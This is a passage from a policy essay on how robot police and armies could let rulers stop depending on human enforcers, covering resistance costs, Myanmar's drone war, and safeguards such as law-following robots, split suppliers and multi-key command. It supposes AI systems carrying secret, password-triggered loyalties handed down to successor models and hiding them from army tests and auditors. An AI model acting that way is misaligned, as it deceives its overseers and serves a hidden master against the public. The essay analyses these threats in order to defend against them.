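If one hit is enough to destroy a $30,000 humanoid robot, the ruler loses about 26 times what the attackers spend, using Jajcay's figure of $1,160 per hit. A ruler with a thousand times their budget could still outlast them. For a four-legged robot that costs $1,600, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Cheap, simple machines are therefore useful to a ruler even if they break easily.

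For civilians, the risk of arrest is a bigger obstacle than money. Burning a robot takes a few dollars' worth of fuel, but its cameras may film whoever does it. Suppose each attack destroys one robot and one attack in ten leads to an arrest. A movement that destroyed 5,000 robots a month would then lose 500 people a month to arrest. If it began with 5,000 people willing to take part, it would run out in ten months unless others replaced them.

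AI would probably help the ruler more than the resistance here. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the ability to design, build, adapt and counter uncrewed systems quickly central to military effectiveness. An AGI could study recordings of every lost robot and have new software ready the next morning. Protesters with equally good AI could look for new weaknesses just as fast, but they would still have to obtain equipment and test it.

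### Machines do not defect

Uprisings rarely win by destroying equipment faster than the state can replace it. They more often win because people stop obeying the ruler.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns did better because more people will join them and because shooting unarmed people turns the ruler's own supporters against the ruler. Security forces defected on a large scale in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. In their statistical model, defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times as likely to succeed.

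Movements have won soldiers over partly because some soldiers had relatives in the crowd or worried about ending up on the losing side. Robots have neither reason to switch sides, so if they replaced soldiers, the same tactics would not work.

The figure of 46 is probably too high an estimate of how much a movement would lose. It comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that their data cannot establish causes, because the data do not show what happened first. If soldiers try to join the winning side, as Naunihal Singh argues they do in coups, then some defected because the campaign was already winning. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded did so without large-scale defections. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials withdrew their support even though the security forces did not defect. A ruler with robot police but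 human officials could still fall that way.

Researchers now dispute whether nonviolence has an advantage at all. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), a book that expanded the article, made the claim famous. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reports that the book misstated some results and that others change when the statistical model is adjusted in modest, reasonable ways. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* also lists their August paper, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong".

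Whoever is right in that dispute, the argument about robots requires only that rulers sometimes fall because enforcers refuse orders, as happened in Bangladesh. Both violent and nonviolent campaigns can cause such refusal. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) finds that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Robots would do none of these things unless someone had built them to refuse certain orders or had hacked them.

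Protesters often lose even against human enforcers. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010. Robots would further weaken protest as a check on governments.

### The leverage that remains

A massacre can still hurt a ruler whose forces stay loyal. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a peaceful funeral procession in occupied East Timor, and a British film-maker recorded it. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how the independence movement then sought allies among Indonesians and foreign governments. It won a referendum in 1999, after Indonesia's dictator had fallen. People would probably be just as outraged if robots did the shooting, but their outrage would change little unless it influenced people the ruler still needed.

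A ruler may need human workers longest, because replacing a police force takes far fewer robots than replacing the workforce of a whole economy. A general strike could still hurt a ruler who already had robot police. But the ruler could use the robots to arrest the strike's organisers, and later strikes would be weaker as machines took over more jobs.

Suppliers have leverage until the country can make its own robots. If foreign companies stopped selling them, a fleet losing 5% of its robots each month would shrink by half in about thirteen and a half months, and one losing 20% would do so in about three. Damaging robots and cutting off replacements therefore work much better together than separately. A ruler who expected this would stockpile spare parts and build factories at home, which would raise the cost of the force before anyone damaged a robot.

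Technicians and operators are the people most like soldiers, and a movement could try to win them over in the same way. Their leverage shrinks as robots learn to repair one another and each operator supervises more machines.

Foreign governments could impose sanctions, but in Stephan and Chenoweth's data, sanctions had no detectable effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. There is weak statistical evidence that sanctions more than doubled violent campaigns' chances of success, and that open support from a foreign state nearly tripled them. One possible reason for the difference is that sanctions also make civilians poorer, including the activists, whereas armed groups can take what they need by force. A ban on selling the country motors, chips and gears for police robots would hurt civilians less, but it would stop working once the country made those parts itself or found another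 seller.

### What cheap drones did for Myanmar's rebels

Cheap machines can help insurgents as well as rulers. In February 2021, Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government, then killed over 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. According to *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by ACLED, which records conflicts worldwide, the army used drones to watch unarmed protesters during the early killings. Many people then took up arms, though they had few guns and no aircraft. The first report of a resistance drone attack came that December. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded over 2,100 resistance drone strike events, many involving commercial drones made for farming or photography.

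In *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, Arnold (2026) argues that drones helped new armed groups survive their first two years and then helped larger groups capture fortified positions. The resistance took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. By late that year, the BBC estimated that the army had stable control of only 21% of the country.

The army then adopted the same weapons. An officer admitted in Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters' drone tactics* (2025) that the army had lost posts to drones because it was "very weak in technology". It acquired Chinese and Russian drones and put jammers in almost all its major bases. It also asked China to stop parts reaching the resistance, and the price of a farm drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*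 cites ACLED as saying that the army can order a thousand drones from China at once, while a resistance group is trying to get two in three months. One small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers.

By mid-2025, the army had stopped the resistance's advance and retaken some towns and roads, but not most of the territory it had lost. In February 2026, the resistance hit a heavily guarded site with an FPV drone, which Stratsea describes as part of a "significant escalation". Kannan (2026) writes in *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* that the war has entered a second, more dangerous phase.

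Drones therefore gave the rebels an advantage for about three years. Much of that advantage came from facing human soldiers. The army was too unpopular to recruit enough men, and it gave up rural posts partly for lack of troops. Rebels sometimes flew unarmed drones over bunkers just to wear down the soldiers' nerves. They would not have these advantages against a garrison of robots, which would need no recruits and could not be demoralised.

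Myanmar's army could not hold the countryside even with about 350,000 personnel and complete control of the air. A robot force of the same size might also struggle there, because it would need charging stations and repair shops that rebels could attack. Insurgents could probably keep such a force out of mountains and forests for years after it took the cities.

### From the battlefield to a city square

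Protesters in a capital city don't have Ukraine's factories, foreign allies and large army, or the forests and long borders that let Myanmar's rebels hide and smuggle parts. If the government's AI reads messages and monitors purchases, police may find a drone workshop before its first drone flies.

The percentages from Ukraine are therefore weak evidence of what protesters could do. Jajcay's 31% measures the effect of military jammers on cheap radio drones near a front line, and nobody has measured how many police robots a crowd can disable. The pace of adaptation is probably a better guide. Most countermeasures in both wars became much less effective within a few years, and some within months, and the side with more money and better suppliers usually recovered faster.

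Police robots have to come close to crowds, which gives crowds one advantage over soldiers at the front. A few people can surround a robot and cover its cameras if it is not allowed to injure anyone, but most people will keep their distance if it is allowed to shoot. Physical resistance therefore works best against governments that limit their use of force, and worst against a ruler who is willing to kill.

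While robots are scarce, a determined movement might delay a robot force in the cities by months. Insurgents in remote areas might delay it by years. Elsewhere, resistance would mostly make the force more expensive and change how it worked. If people kept breaking $30,000 humanoids, a ruler might rely more on drones. Drones are cheap to replace but cannot arrest anyone, so more people might die.

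Jamming robots could backfire on protesters. The radio link to a human operator is one of the easiest parts of a robot to attack, and a cable protects the link but limits where the robot can go. A ruler whose robots kept losing contact would therefore have good reason to let software make the decisions. The force would then need fewer operators, and operators may be the last people in it who could refuse an order to shoot.

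## Whether the lag gives time for safeguards

Rulers still need human enforcers while the lag lasts, which may give legislatures, courts and armies time to set rules for robots first. Whether a robot could refuse an order to shoot depends on those rules and on how engineers build it. If robots could refuse, a ruler would gain much less by replacing people with them.

### The hopeful argument

No ruler can replace an army without its help. Officers write the specifications for new equipment and test it, legislators vote the money, and judges can block a purchase. AI could help all of them. An AGI could test a draft law against thousands of imagined coups and report where the law failed, or check every line of a robot's software.

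Vermeer and colleagues argue that designs and standards for robots are still easy to change because the industry is young. They point to aviation, where the United States set up separate bodies to regulate flying, investigate crashes and secure airports. They want governments to start now, since "after the technology arrives, it is likely too late".

A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove the safeguards first, but Forethought argues that some of them, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, can't be changed without the other side's agreement. It also expects many leaders to seize power only if an easy opportunity comes up, so even safeguards that a determined leader could defeat might prevent most attempts. Because nobody knows who will control the best AI, even powerful people have a reason to want limits on whoever does.

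### Why some of the time runs out before AGI

A safeguard has to be in place before the danger it guards against, and some of the dangers come early. Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its owners but works for someone else. Suppose a company has automated its AI research, and its chief executive tells the AI systems doing that research to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model builds it into its successor, and years later a descendant designs the software for the army's robots. Even thorough testing by the army might not reveal the loyalty, because a very capable AI would be trying to get the robots through the tests.

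Today a plot like this would take a lot of technical work, and the people doing it could raise the alarm. That protection disappears once AI does the work, which may happen before AGI.

Crises could also shorten the time available for safeguards. A country at war could rush robots into service with too little vetting, and Forethought worries that a pandemic or natural disaster could let a head of state bring in AI under emergency powers.

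The dates below are invented. They assume that AGI arrives in 2029 and that the lag lasts seven years.

| Year | What happens | Safeguard needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI does most of the research at a leading AI company | Logs of every change to a model, review by several people, outside audits |
| 2029 | AGI arrives and governments start replacing office staff | Rules on whose orders government AI follows |
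| 2031 | The army writes its requirements for ground robots | A law on which orders robots must refuse, and a choice of several suppliers |
| 2033 | Factories start mass production | Limits on police robots, and locks that stop one person from commanding too many machines |
| 2034 | The first large units enter service | Inspectors who can test the robots and take them out of service |
| 2036 | Refusal by human enforcers no longer stops an order | None that depends on the ruler needing people |

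In this example, the first deadline falls a year before the lag begins. A war scare in 2030 could bring the later deadlines forward, because the army might buy the first robots that worked, under whatever rules existed at the time. An elected leader could also take control of the legislature and courts without robots, and then write the rules personally.

Some of the deadlines are flexible, because engineers can replace a robot's software after delivery. A law passed in 2034 could still change which orders the robots refuse. A hidden loyalty is harder to fix late, because the AI that has it might help write the replacement software.

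### Machines that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. This would be a big change for an army. Forethought notes that today's military AI only follows instructions, and that human operators are responsible for ensuring its use is legal. If robots replaced the operators too, nobody would be left to ensure that. Davidson says in AXRP's interview that current US law might allow the army to program robots simply to obey the president.

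To build a law-following robot, a developer would write down how it must behave, train it on those rules, and have several independent teams search for situations in which it would still help a coup. Once the robot was in service, reviewers would read its logs, because some plots can be detected only by looking at many orders together, each of which seems harmless alone.

The law doesn't always make clear which orders a robot should follow. If a president declares an election void and a court disagrees, the robot has to decide which of them to obey. A plotter could use AI to write a convincing legal argument for each order. The robot may also lack the facts, since an order to guard a building looks the same whether the people inside are terrorists or legislators.

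Commanders have the more practical fear that robots will disobey lawful orders in battle. An enemy might even provoke this, for instance by faking a court ruling. A hypothetical example shows why the fear is reasonable and how to reduce it. Suppose an army's robots receive a million orders a year, of which 100 are illegal. All 100 illegal orders and 9,900 of the lawful ones involve using force inside the country. The robots refuse 95% of illegal orders and mistakenly refuse 0.1% of lawful ones.

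| Orders the robots may refuse | Illegal orders refused | Lawful orders refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Only the 10,000 on using force at home | 95 | About 10 | 90% |

If robots judged every order, more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and commanders would soon demand that the feature be switched off. If they judged only orders to use force at home, the army would lose almost nothing in a foreign war. Most domestic operations can also wait an hour while a judge reviews a disputed order. This narrower rule wouldn't cover war crimes abroad, but it would cover the orders that matter most for a ruler's power at home.

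But refusing may not be enough. In Davidson's example, a secretly loyal tenth of the army succeeds because the other 90% do nothing. To stop it, the law-following robots would have to defend the parliament against other robots, and commanders would like that even less than refusal. As a compromise, robots could alert judges and legislators and keep guarding any building they were already guarding.

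### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies not depend on one AI company. If each of five companies supplied a fifth of the robots, a secret loyalty in one company's AI would affect only a fifth of the force.

Whether splitting the army equally among five suppliers helps depends on whether the loyal robots would resist the compromised ones. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. With one supplier, the chance of a compromised army is 5%. With five, a plotter would need at least three compromised suppliers to control most of the army, and the chance of that is only about 0.1%, even assuming they all served the same plotter. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 23% (1 − 0.95^5). Five suppliers are far safer than one if the loyal robots resist and a plotter needs most of the army, but more dangerous if the loyal robots stand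 aside and a fifth is enough.

Forethought's proposal avoids part of this problem because AI from several companies would help develop the military systems, instead of the companies just dividing up the fleet. One company's AI could then check another's work for tampering. This works only if the companies are about equally good. If one is far ahead, its rivals may not understand what they are checking, and generals will object to accepting worse robots than the enemy's. Suppliers may also be less independent than they appear, for example if they all train on the same data or use the same chips.

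### No one person in command of too many machines

A few battalions have been enough for some coups. If one robot is as effective as one soldier, 2,000 robots might be enough, which is 2% of a force of 100,000. A rule to prevent one-person coups would therefore have to set quite a low limit on how many robots anyone could direct alone.

Forethought suggests sending orders through several officials, or requiring several senior people to approve them, and perhaps letting judges veto them. Engineers could build this into the robots. Each approver would hold a secret digital key, and the robots would ignore an order to deploy in the capital unless, say, three of five keyholders had signed it. The keyholders might be the defence minister, the head of the army, a senior judge and the leaders of the two largest parties in parliament.

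Armies value a single commander because shared command is slow, and an enemy could paralyse the force by killing three keyholders. Applying the rule only to operations inside the country would reduce that danger, though it would need an exception for invasion. A president could also fill all five posts with loyalists over time, and whoever maintains the software that checks the signatures might be able to bypass the check.

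The United States is centralizing control of its drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for solidifying it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could apply the same safeguards to every machine, but without them it would put more machines under one commander's control.

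### Looking for hidden loyalties

Auditors who only talk to a model are unlikely to find a well-hidden loyalty. Suppose the loyalty becomes active when someone says a password of six words, each chosen at random from a list of 2,000. There are about 6.4 × 10^19 possible passwords, so auditors testing a million a second would need about two million years to try them all.

Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced the data, and the record of who changed that code and when. Different teams would control different stages of development, so no single team could tamper with all of them. After training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model, and store it in several safe places. An inspector could later check that a robot was running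 the version that had passed the audit. A separate team would try to plant a loyalty to test whether the auditors noticed.

The fingerprint doesn't help if the company computed it after the loyalty was already there. The audit may fail if the auditors' AI is much weaker than the AI they are checking, which is likely if one company is far ahead. Companies will also resist showing outsiders their most valuable secrets. Forethought's fallback is for the company's own staff to run the deepest audits, but those staff report to the executives they are supposed to check.

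### Keeping people in the police

A legislature could also limit how far the police automate, for example by requiring a human officer at every arrest or at least one operator for every ten machines. With 100,000 machines on duty around the clock, the operator rule would keep about 42,000 operators in the force, compared with about 4,200 if each ran a hundred machines. A ruler would find it much harder to handpick the larger group.

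A legal limit on police robots is the most direct way to preserve officers' ability to refuse orders, and it requires no breakthrough in AI safety. If a government repealed the limit or bought far more robots than it allowed, the change would be visible and would warn people while the government still needed human police.

But police robots might save lives. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait where a frightened officer would fire, and a police chief could fairly ask why officers should die to guard against a coup that may never happen. A ban might also be hard to enforce. Vermeer and colleagues, who want to ban the production and sale of armed general-purpose robots for civilian use, warn that companies can follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that inspectors may struggle to check large numbers of robots.

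A limit on police robots would also have to stop the government from using the army's robots or taking over civilian ones instead. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act keeps the army out of most police work, but the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions.

### The American rules at the end of 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) defines such weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires senior officials to approve some kinds of autonomous weapon but, contrary to a common belief, does not require a person to approve each attack. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) says its procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate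 within a limited area and can be stopped.

Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that officials can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Forethought expects mistakes in this kind of crisis. Also, in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days and aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Democrats in Congress fear that the update will weaken safety testing and human control, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*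 (Tan, 2026) supports a more modest update, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The directive binds only the Defense Department, so a city police force or an immigration agency could buy robots without following it. Even within the army, a rule about weapons might not apply to an unarmed robot that holds people down and drags them to a van.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about another safeguard, the terms on which companies supply AI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented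 coercive action against the company.

This is an early test of Forethought's hope that governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own. Anthropic's refusal supports that hope, but a government can punish a company for refusing and can look for another supplier that accepts its terms. An "any lawful use" term also protects people only as well as the law does. If Davidson is right that the law may allow robots built to obey the president, the term may allow them too.

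The disputed safeguards were more relevant to domestic policing than the directive is, because they dealt with mass surveillance, which would help a government find its opponents. But they concerned one company's contract with the Pentagon, so they would not stop a police force from buying robots that ran on another company's AI.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

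Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any country can block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an agreement that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The conference agreed to elaborate "an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

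ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks will run for two more years, with 2028 as the target. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", but campaigners called it a delay. The campaigners have the better case because Russia and the United States can each still block binding rules in 2028. In the invented timetable above, 2028 is also the year the first safeguards have to be working. Countries that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, though probably without the states that make the most advanced weapons.

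Even a strong treaty would probably not protect protesters. The drafts in Geneva were about international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, and the convention's text excludes riots and similar disturbances. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it domestically, and governments could agree to a similar exception for robots.

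### Buying more time

Governments could also slow AI down. In AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, explains the plan in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify that it does. Companies publish how they train their AI, including the values they put into it, and rivals are allowed to catch up.

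Those last two measures would help with secret loyalties. A company that had to publish its training methods would find it harder to hide one, and auditors could use AI about as good as the AI they were checking. Kokotajlo also argues that many Americans have reason to want such a deal because the United States might stop being a democracy without it. He says this reason doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. A president can't easily use them to win a political struggle at home, but could use superintelligence that way.

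Plan A would do less to delay robots. In its scenario, tens of millions of robots are working before AI matches top experts. If the agreement then collapsed, the plan calls for destroying the data centres built since the agreement began, so that a new race would start roughly where the old one stopped, but the robots would remain. Slowing AI therefore works best to preserve the role of human enforcers if governments also limit police and military robots.

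The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. A reader's comment on the project's announcement suggests that politicians who come to fear AI companies might take them over. That could slow the companies down, but it would also put the best AI under a single government, which is one of the situations Forethought most wants to avoid.

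Legislators who expect a long lag may start work on safeguards too late. If they expect twelve years and plan to start serious work in year seven, but the lag lasts only six, they will start a year too late. If they start at once and the lag does last twelve years, they will mainly have to revise some early rules. Lee's median forecast of fifty years is especially easy to misuse here, because it is not about police robots.

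Expecting a short lag is itself risky, because a government that believes its rival will have a robot army in three years may buy robots before anyone has checked whom they obey.

The early safeguards should depend less on forecasts of police robots than the later ones do. Limits on police robots can wait until suitable robots are close, but audits and controls on AI research have to be ready by the time AI takes over that research. If that happens in 2028, a legislator who expects police robots in 2045 needs the audits and controls just as soon as one who expects the robots in 2032.
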